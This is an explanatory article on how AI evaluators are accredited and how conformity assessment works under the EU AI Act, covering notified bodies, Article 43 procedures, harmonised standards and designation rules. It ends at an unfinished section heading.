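# Accrediting the Evaluators of AI Systems

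## What does it mean to accredit an evaluator?

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of testing, inspection, auditing or certification. Anyone who examines an AI system and reports a finding is an evaluator in the broad sense, and no one needs permission to use the title. Accreditation is meant to give buyers and regulators a reason to rely on an examination they cannot repeat themselves. Laboratories and certifiers already seek it for work on products such as radio equipment and lifts, and EU legislators extended its use to AI in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, amended in July 2026). Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.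 For some systems, an outside body must do the checking.

The provider of an AI system claims that the system meets the requirements. A conformity assessment body checks this claim, an accreditation body checks the conformity assessment body, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body.

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The thing assessed can be a product, process, service, person or organisation, and the assessment can also show that it does not meet the requirements. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. A researcher who probes an AI model and reports whatever looked worrying has evaluated it, perhaps very well, but the work is not a conformity assessment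 without a stated requirement to compare the findings with.

### First, second and third parties

Conformity assessment is first-party when the organisation that provides the object being assessed does the work itself. It is also first-party when an outside consultant carries out an internal audit on the provider's behalf and under its control. By the same logic, red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, is first-party if the provider hires and directs the red team, regardless of whose name is on the report.

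Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object being assessed, such as a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it. ISO/IEC also count both consumer organisations and the regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

None of these definitions depends on who pays for the assessment. A third-party certifier commonly works under a contract with the company it assesses. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised this arrangement in the AI Act. The standard distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no provider controls can still favour passing a company because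 it hopes for next year's contract.

### What different evaluators check

Suppose a company sells software that watches customers' faces at a ticket counter and labels each customer angry, upset or content, so that a supervisor can step in. The software watches only customers because the AI Act bans most emotion recognition of employees at work. Several kinds of evaluator could examine it, and each would answer a different question.

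Testing determines one or more characteristics of the software by following a procedure. Inspection also includes a judgement of whether the requirements are met, which may rest on the inspector's professional opinion where the requirements are general. In an audit, the evaluator fixes the requirements beforehand, gathers information and decides how far the object meets them. The object is usually a management system, the set of documented procedures by which a company runs its work. In certification, a third party reviews such evidence and formally states that a product, a management system or a person meets the requirements. For each of these activities, the evaluator itself has to meet a standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

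| Activity | Standard for the evaluator | What the evaluator could establish in the ticket-counter case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing and calibration laboratories | How often the software's labels match those in a reference set of faces |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies | Whether the installation at a given counter fits the requirements |
| Management-system audit and certification | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that audit and certify management systems | Whether the company has sound procedures for design, testing and monitoring, and follows them |
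| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products, processes and services | Whether the software meets a list of product requirements |
| Certification of persons | ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people | Whether an individual tester or auditor has the competence that a certification scheme demands |

These five standards cover the evaluator's competence, its impartiality and the consistency of its methods. They contain no requirements for AI systems, so those have to come from a law or another standard.

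Jacobs and colleagues, who work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, point out that a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has not demonstrated that it can assess a technical system, while an inspection body accredited under ISO/IEC 17020 has not demonstrated that it can assess a quality management system. A company could therefore hold a genuine management-system certificate for the ticket-counter software even if no outsider had ever run the software. The certificate would be evidence about the company's procedures, but a buyer could mistake it for evidence that the software is accurate.

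### Accreditation in EU law

The EU's accreditation rules come from *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which defines accreditation as an attestation by a national accreditation body that a conformity assessment body meets the harmonised standards, and any additional sector requirements, for "a specific conformity assessment activity". Harmonised standards are European standards written at the European Commission's request, and here they are the European editions of the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

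Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, or relies on another state's if running its own would not be economically sustainable. The body exercises public authority and may not make a profit. It may not sell testing, certification or consultancy, own shares in a conformity assessment body, or compete with other accreditation bodies. Without the ban on competition, a weak laboratory could shop around for the most lenient accreditor. With narrow exceptions, a laboratory must apply in the country where it is established. Accreditation does not guarantee these safeguards worldwide, since under the ISO/IEC vocabulary an accreditor's authority may come from government, but also from contracts or market acceptance alone.

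A conformity assessment body first asks an accreditor to evaluate its competence in a named activity. The accreditor's assessors examine the body, and different people then decide whether to accredit it. If they do, the body receives a certificate and the accreditor continues to monitor it. If the body loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations, the accreditor must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the body can appeal.

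Readers learn very little from the word "accredited" alone, because the certificate covers a specific activity. A laboratory may be accredited to measure radio emissions but not to test software that analyses faces, so the scope printed on the certificate is the first thing to read.

### How a notified body differs

A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under a particular EU product law. *Notification*, a guidance page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the state formally tells the European Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the body. The national authority responsible for this step is called the notifying authority.

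Accreditation is a technical finding that a conformity assessment body is competent, and any such body may seek it, even for purely voluntary work. Notification confers a legal power, so an accredited laboratory that has not been notified cannot issue the certificate that the AI Act requires from a notified body. In Germany, DAkkS grants accreditation, while the Bundesnetzagentur is the notifying authority for radio equipment and will take on the corresponding tasks under the AI Act.

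The two usually go together, because accreditation is the preferred way for a candidate to prove its technical competence. However, in the preamble to the 2008 regulation, the European Union's legislators accepted that national authorities may consider themselves able to evaluate the candidates. A state that evaluates candidates itself must give the Commission and the other member states all the documents they need to verify the competence of the bodies it selects.

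### Who accredits the accreditors

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and no higher authority accredits them. The 2008 regulation requires every national accreditation body in the EU to belong to a single recognised association, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), and to undergo regular peer evaluations that EA organises. Evaluators from other national bodies examine each body's structure, staff and procedures, and EA publishes the outcome. Outside stakeholders may help supervise the system as a whole but may not take part in individual evaluations.

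Once an accreditation body passes peer evaluation, national authorities in the EU are legally required to accept its accreditation certificates, as well as the reports and certificates of the laboratories and certifiers it has accredited. As EA explains, this duty applies only to the scope in which the body passed. One objection to peer evaluation is that evaluators judge colleagues who will later judge them. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring each member state to monitor its own accreditation body and by giving the Commission oversight of the peer-evaluation rules, so in Europe the chain of oversight ends with governments.

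Two organisations used to run the equivalent arrangements worldwide: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification. They have merged into Global ACI, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. According to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), Global ACI began full operations on 1 January 2026, with one Multilateral Recognition Arrangement replacing the earlier two. IAF ceased operations the same day. Existing accreditations remain valid, and the old ILAC and IAF marks can stay in use during the transition. Six regional groups, including EA, continue to support the peer evaluations, which assess accreditation bodies against their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

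Accreditors join the global arrangement separately for each type of activity. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* lists the Lithuanian accreditation agency for testing and inspection from January 2018, but for the certification of persons and of management systems only from July 2019.

A laboratory's customer can use the same report in several countries. HKAS's *FAQ / Information*, from Hong Kong's accreditation service, says that partner accreditors treat a report with the HKAS endorsement as having the same technical validity as one with their own. An exporter should therefore not need to repeat the test in each country. But the agreement is between accreditation bodies and does not by itself oblige a government to accept anything. Regulators have to write it into their rules, which is why NATA's *Specifying the Use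 of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from the Australian accreditor, explains to them how to cite the new arrangement. Recognition of a foreign laboratory's report also does not make that laboratory an EU notified body.

### One product, followed up the chain

The AI Act treats the ticket-counter software as a biometric system, so its provider must go to a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. In this example, the provider has not fully applied either.

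The provider acts first, by writing the technical documentation, declaring that the software conforms with EU law and affixing the CE marking, which makes it responsible for that conformity. It remains responsible even after an outside body has agreed that the software conforms. The provider knows the software best but also has the most to gain from a favourable assessment.

Next, a testing laboratory runs version 3.1 on 10,000 labelled images and finds that the software agrees with the labels 88% of the time. The laboratory vouches for that figure only for the version, images and method it used. Whoever set the requirement decides whether 88% is good enough. Whether the images resemble the people who come to the counter depends on how the test set was chosen.

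The notified body reviews the documentation and the provider's quality management system, draws on the test results and issues a certificate. The body vouches that, on the evidence it examined, the system meets the requirements within the scope of the assessment. It does not promise that the software will label the next customer correctly or that the ticket office will use the labels sensibly. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a completed conformity assessment will often not justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement, and that the CE marking does not protect against product liability.

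The national accreditation body has found the notified body competent to certify products of this kind. It may examine a sample of the notified body's files, but it does not certify the software, and a properly accredited body can still issue a mistaken certificate. The notifying authority gives the notified body legal standing but does no further measurement. At the top, the peer evaluators vouch for how the accreditation body works and have no reason to see the software.

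So all the information in the chain about the product itself comes from the provider, the laboratory and the notified body at the bottom. The upper links make careless work less likely and give someone the power to act on it, but they aren't designed to detect a badly chosen test set.

### Where AI strains the chain

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day of assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination is inconclusive for systems that continue to learn in use, and for "black-box" systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their construction. They want the assessor also to examine how the provider handles changes and surprises, and to keep the system under surveillance while it operates. Accreditors have an institutional interest in more surveillance, but the argument holds up regardless of that interest. Version 3.2 of the ticket-counter software may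 behave differently from 3.1, and even an unchanged version can get worse if summer customers differ from those in the test images.

This matters less for the many AI systems that do not learn in use, because a provider can at least freeze a version and identify it exactly. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but deciding which updates are substantial is difficult. A frozen version is still unpredictable, because no test set covers every face and camera angle.

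Immature test methods are the harder problem, because more frequent checks would not fix them. Accreditation assumes that there is a procedure a laboratory can follow competently. But two competent laboratories can report different accuracy for the same software if they use different sets of labelled faces, and both can deserve their accreditation. Emotion recognition raises a deeper doubt, because the labels typically record what human annotators thought a face expressed. A high score therefore shows agreement with the annotators, and the customer may have felt something else. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU legislators wrote of serious concerns about the scientific basis of inferring emotions. Accreditation can make a laboratory careful and consistent, but it cannot ensure that the test measures the right thing.

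Accreditors also need staff who can tell a good AI evaluator from a poor one. *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025), from European co-operation for Accreditation, asks the Commission to consider AI explicitly when it revises the 2008 regulation. It also calls for continued capacity building so that accreditors are consistently competent in emerging sectors across all member states. The Commission's work programme for 2026 included an update of the wider product-law framework, but on 5 October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, still described that reform as upcoming. It also complained that member states differ considerably in how they apply and supervise their shared product rules.

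## Which AI systems must an outside body examine under EU law, and against what standards?

Most high-risk AI systems will reach the EU market without an outside examination. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider carries out the whole conformity assessment itself in seven of the eight high-risk areas of use that the Act lists. The Act requires a notified body only for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, for which product law generally required one already.

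Providers do not have to follow these procedures yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

### The procedures in Article 43

An AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose, if that purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Section A now contains eleven laws,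 on goods ranging from toys to medical devices.

The provider of a system covered by points 2 to 8 of Annex III (everything on the list except biometrics) follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, that its technical documentation meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. The provider does not have to show the documentation to any outsider unless a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, asks for it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the periodic audits a notified body would carry out, so the provider checks its quality management system only once.

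Biometrics, in point 1, covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the provider must use a notified body under Annex VII. The provider normally picks the body, but when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. The Omnibus preamble also makes the Commission responsible for pre-market assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

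For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. If a system falls under both annexes, the product law's procedure applies.

| Type of high-risk system | Procedure | Must an outside body take part? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), standards fully applied | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | No | 2 December 2027 |
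| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Procedure in the product law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually, but some product laws exempt manufacturers that apply harmonised standards | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems will stay outside these procedures even after the dates in the table. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without an assessment as long as its design does not change significantly. A company with a biometric product nearly ready therefore has a reason to launch it in November 2027. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

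### What a notified body does under Annex VII

The provider first asks a notified body to assess its quality management system. The application lists every AI system that the quality management system covers and provides the technical documentation for each. It also contains the procedures that Article 17 requires, including those for design control, testing, data management, risk management and monitoring after sale. The provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot run several applications in parallel and keep the most favourable result.

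The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the provider later wants to change the approved quality management system or add an AI system to the list, it must tell the body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

The provider makes a further application for each AI system it intends to sell. The body examines the technical documentation against Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which covers risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The body can get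 access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted every other reasonable means of checking and has made a reasoned request.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for an Annex III system. If the system fails, the body must explain why in detail. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

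After certification, the provider must report any change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The body also audits the provider periodically. It may enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may retest a certified system during an audit.

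Annex VII gives a notified body strong powers, but a body that is satisfied with the provider's tests need not run any of its own. Two certificates issued under the same procedure could therefore rest on very different amounts of independent testing.

### Three systems under the rules

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare every face at a stadium gate with photographs of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, because the system identifies people at a distance and without their active involvement. Software that only confirms that a ticket holder is who she claims to be would not count. The company can choose internal control, rather than assessment by a notified body, only if it has applied standards for the Act's Section 2 requirements. The only AI Act standard with legal effect so far covers quality management, which falls under Section 3, so applying it alone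 does not give the company that choice. If nothing changes by December 2027, the company will need a notified body. The body's certificate would not settle whether the club may scan its visitors at all, because that depends on data-protection law.

A tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates falls under point 4 of Annex III, on employment. Its provider uses internal control whether or not harmonised standards exist. The stadium cameras, by contrast, must go to a notified body if there are no such standards, even though a biased ranking could deny jobs to far more people than the cameras could keep out of the stadium. In the original preamble to the AI Act, the legislators explained that they wanted to limit outside assessment of systems unrelated to product safety, at least in an initial phase, because certifiers' experience lay in that field. The Commission can extend Annex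 VII to the other listed uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

The Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it does only narrow procedural work and does not materially influence a decision. A tool that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but one that ranks people would not, because a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

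The last example is software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes from I to III. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, for which the manufacturer needs a notified body. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. Under the most comprehensive medical device procedure, the notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation. From August 2028 the examination must also cover the AI Act's requirements, and the manufacturer may add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system. An existing medical device body can do this work under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

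The Commission may still reduce the requirements for that software. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as particular AI Act requirements do, and it can then limit those requirements for the products concerned.

### Where product procedures fit AI badly

Product laws assign their assessment procedures according to the hazards of boilers, boats or lifts, and most of them predate the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues examined what happens when the AI Act borrows those procedures. They read the Act together with the laws then in Section A and built a table with procedures as rows and product categories as columns. Crosses mark the procedures a manufacturer may use for each product, and small numbers show which ones it must combine and which are alternatives. Of the 31 entries in the inventory behind the table, 16 are standard procedures or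 variants, called modules, from a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product laws.

A gas boiler shows how the table works. For boilers made in series, the manufacturer must use Module B, in which a notified body examines the design, and then add one of four production procedures, such as Module F, a check that the finished boilers match the approved design. If the boiler contains an AI component that cuts off the gas when the flame behaves abnormally, Modules B and F could establish that the boiler matches a sound design, but neither includes an audit of how the manufacturer tests software updates or follows up failures in customers' homes.

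Annex VII closely resembles Module H1, which combines an audit of the whole quality management system with an examination of the design, but the researchers found H1 only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Modules B, C, F and G do not require audits of the quality management system. Under the original AI Act, the notified body had to apply the parts of Annex VII on technical documentation to products assessed under these modules, but not the parts on quality management. An AI system could therefore pass even if no one had audited the company's quality management system.

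In November 2025 the Commission proposed to correct this in the Digital Omnibus. Its draft required an assessment of the quality management system but deleted the reference to the technical checks. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this merely reversed the gap. Under Module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, a notified body could have approved a product by auditing the company, without examining the AI system itself.

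The final text met that objection. Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the quality management system, including the later audits. It also keeps the notified body's examination of the technical documentation, its power to demand or run tests, its access to the model as a last resort, and the duty to retrain a system that fails because of its training data. *Technology and Regulation* accepted the paper in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, one week before the regulation appeared in the Official Journal, so the paper's criticism of Article 43(3) applies to texts that are no longer law.

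The most basic remaining objection is that an AI system inside a product becomes high-risk only if product law already requires a third-party assessment of the product. A product harmless enough not to need one may become more dangerous when its manufacturer adds AI, but the AI Act does not take this into account. The Omnibus narrowed the high-risk class further. An AI component no longer becomes high-risk by this route if its product needs outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

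AI in a custom-made medical device can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category even when everyone agrees that the risk is high. A custom-made device follows a written prescription for one patient, and the Medical Devices Regulation exempts such devices from third-party assessment, apart from class III implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software whose output informs decisions that could lead to a patient's death. Because no third party has to assess the device, the AI in it does not count as high-risk, and its provider avoids both assessment by a notified body and all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They think legislators probably did not intend this gap and call for an urgent correction, but the Omnibus did not close it. The gap may be narrow in practice, because the medical device rules do not treat mass-produced products as custom-made merely because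 someone adapts them for a user. A diagnostic program sold to hundreds of hospitals would not qualify as custom-made, though a model built for a single patient might.

Jacobs and colleagues also raised a question of interpretation that the Omnibus largely answers. Some product laws, such as those on toys and certain boats, let manufacturers skip the notified body if they apply harmonised standards. On a literal reading, these products never "require" a third-party assessment, so their AI components would never be high-risk. The researchers argued for the opposite reading, and the new text supports it by treating high-risk status and the manufacturer's choice of procedure as separate matters. The manufacturer can still skip the notified body, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Section 2. Article 43(3) does not specify who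 then assesses the quality management system. The parts of Annex VII that it refers to give this task to a notified body, but the preamble says that high-risk status alone should not force a manufacturer to use one.

Machinery no longer belongs in the table because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. That regulation already requires a notified body for machines in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, but the manufacturer can choose Modules B and C together, Module G or Module H. The Commission's mandate to add requirements does not change these modules, so the mismatch that legislators have just fixed for boilers and lifts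 could persist for industrial robots.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

The requirements in Section 2 are broad. For example, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into specific requirements that engineers can build to and assessors can check.

The process begins with a standardisation request from the Commission, which issued one for AI in May 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025 with a version for high-risk systems. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC handle the work through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, who write a draft. Outsiders can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on it.

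A finished standard has no legal effect until the European Commission adopts a decision citing it in the Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it first assesses whether the standard meets the request and the legal requirements. Once the standard is cited, anyone who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements it covers. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

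The Commission's assessment appears to be more than a formality. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Companies can already obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, but the Commission concluded that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ too much from those of Article 17. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

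Work on the standards was running late, so in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed it up. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, standards due in the last quarter of 2026 could skip the final vote if the vote at the enquiry stage was positive. This saves time, but national bodies cannot vote on changes the experts make after the enquiry.

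The first result was EN 18286:2026, a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published on 30 July, presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17 and describes it as covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The announcement's claim that "this standard changes everything" was premature, because the Commission had not yet cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from a Spanish engineering portal, reports that the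 Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard with a citation so far. Others in preparation cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging (the automatic recording of what a system does). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), both entries in a standards seller's catalogue, show that the July 2026 editions of the logging and cybersecurity standards still carry the draft prefix "prEN". EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. At that pace, standards that CEN and CENELEC adopt by the summer of 2027 could still take effect before the rules for biometrics apply, provided that the Commission finds nothing seriously wrong with them.

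The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could help providers understand their duties, but it would not let the provider of a biometric system choose internal control, because Article 43 allows a provider that choice only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications.

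### More standards, fewer outside assessments

As standards are completed, outside bodies will have to examine fewer AI systems. At present every provider of stadium cameras would need a notified body, because the set of standards is incomplete. Once the Commission has cited standards for all the requirements in Section 2, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own system. The same will apply to AI in toys and other products whose manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body.

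The idea behind this is sensible. Without a standard, someone has to judge what "appropriate accuracy" means for a particular system, and the provider has an interest in the answer. If a standard sets the measurement and the threshold, little is left to judge, and a market surveillance authority can repeat the check later. EU product law has long treated ordinary goods this way.

The idea works less well where a standard leaves room for judgement. A standard for identification software might prescribe how to calculate an error rate but let the provider choose the test images and the acceptable rate. The provider could then apply the standard in full and still make the most important decisions alone. The content of the coming standards therefore matters more than the number the Commission cites. The Commission's checklist for reviewing them includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves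 no room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission cites a standard only with restrictions, the provider must also take the restricted part to a notified body.

The timing of the standards also affects demand for notified bodies. If the standards are late, all providers of new biometric systems will need a notified body at once in December 2027, but if they are on time, providers may hardly need one at all. An organisation has to decide whether to hire biometrics specialists and seek designation before it knows which will happen. Some providers may use a notified body voluntarily to reassure customers, but that income is much less certain than income from a legal obligation.

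### Should standards committees decide questions of rights?

Suppose the stadium cameras wrongly flag one in a thousand white visitors and three in a thousand black visitors. Whether that accuracy is "appropriate" is only partly a technical matter, because someone has to decide which errors to count, which groups to compare and how large a difference to tolerate. Critics argue that legislatures and courts should make these choices, and that the AI Act in effect passes them to a private committee. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the Act is modelled here on product safety law, unlike earlier EU digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

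Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, took the objection to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice has held. It complained that a few large companies dominated the work on AI. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants name their clients, and it called for public access to meeting minutes.

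The Commission replied that writing technical specifications takes industrial expertise and that companies are their main users. It sends officials to JTC 21 as observers, reviews every standard before citing it and can refuse to cite it. Bodies that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups take part with EU funding, and the small-business body leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard. The Commission also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

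That survey is weak evidence of balance. The Commission holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent, the membership list does not show their professional affiliations, and the "independents" may include consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wants to identify. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay an expert to attend every meeting for years. The Commission's power to refuse a standard is a better answer to concerns about balance, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it is prepared to find a standard inadequate. But the Commission acknowledges that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the correct procedure and aligns with the law. Where the law requires only what is "appropriate", many different thresholds could meet that condition.

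The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and has taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable. It also encouraged the Commission to press those organisations for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. The decision settles whether the Commission did its job properly, but an inquiry into administration could not resolve the political question of whether a technical committee should be drawing lines about discrimination.

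Following a harmonised standard creates only a rebuttable presumption of conformity, so a market surveillance authority can still show that a system breaches the Act even if its provider followed every clause. A black supporter whom the cameras wrongly turn away can also still bring a discrimination claim. However, both remedies come after the harm, and both require obtaining evidence about error rates that the provider is likely to hold.

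## How does a body become entitled to assess AI systems in the EU?

A company that wants to certify AI systems under the AI Act needs its national notifying authority to designate it as a notified body. Articles 28 to 39 of the Act govern designation, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that the rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties of AI providers but did not change the date for designations. A body can therefore apply long before any provider needs its services, if its country has appointed a notifying authority. In June 2026, two thirds of member states had not finished doing so.

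### The application

Suppose a certification company in Copenhagen wants to assess the ticket-counter software from the earlier example, which labels customers' emotions from video. Article 29 requires it to apply in the country where it is established, as it would for accreditation. In Denmark, it would apply to the Agency for Digital Government, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how member states implement the Act.

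The application describes the assessment work, the procedures and the types of AI system for which the company claims to be competent. The company attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise, it must supply other documents that prove it meets the requirements.

Article 28 lets a member state leave the assessment of applicants, and their later monitoring, to its national accreditation body. Whichever body does the assessment, the people who carry it out may not also decide on the notification. The notifying authority may not sell consultancy or do the work it approves others to do. It also needs enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. An authority that has previously approved only lift inspectors is unlikely to have all of these staff already.

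If the Danish authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool run by the Commission. The notification sets out the company's activities, the types of AI system concerned and the proof of competence. Under Article 30, the Commission and the other states then have two weeks to object if the proof is an accreditation certificate, or two months if it consists of other documents. If it consists of other documents, the Danish authority must also explain how it will regularly supervise the company.

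If no one objects to the national authority's decision, the company can start work. If someone does, the Commission consults the company and the member states involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. Article 35 provides for identification numbers and public lists of notified bodies, which the Commission keeps in its NANDO database.

### Independence, staff and insurance

Article 31 requires the applicant to have legal personality under national law and to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The applicant may still use an AI system it has assessed if it needs the system for its own operations.

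The Act bars the body, its top management and its assessment staff from being directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They may not represent anyone who does these things either. The Act also forbids any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. The Copenhagen company could not, for example, advise the maker of the ticket-counter software on how to pass an assessment and then carry out that assessment.

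The rules are less clear about what a body's sister company may do. The ban on involvement covers the body, its top management and its assessors, and does not mention affiliates that sell advice. But the body must organise itself to safeguard its impartiality, and a notifying authority could reasonably ask how it does so if its parent company earns consultancy fees from the same customers.

The body needs permanent access to enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the Act's technical requirements. Article 31 makes recruiting them harder, because many of the people who best understand high-risk AI systems build them for a living and would have to give up that work to join the body.

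The body's staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors must keep what they learn confidential, except from their own country's notifying authorities or where the law requires disclosure. Confidentiality matters more here than in most product certification because the body may obtain a company's training data and, as a last resort, the model itself. The body must also meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements". BSI (2026), a British certification group with long experience as a notified body, lists this among the requirements it does not find in other product laws.

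The body must take out appropriate liability insurance, unless its member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum sum. Insurers will presumably have to price the risk with almost no history of claims over AI certificates.

A small body can subcontract some of the work it lacks the expertise to do. The Copenhagen company could ask a specialist laboratory to run the software on a set of test images. Article 33 would require it to get the provider's agreement, make sure the laboratory meets Article 31, and tell the notifying authority. The company would remain fully responsible for the laboratory's work. It must also employ people who can judge that work, so it can't rely entirely on outside experts.

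### Which accreditation standard fits the work

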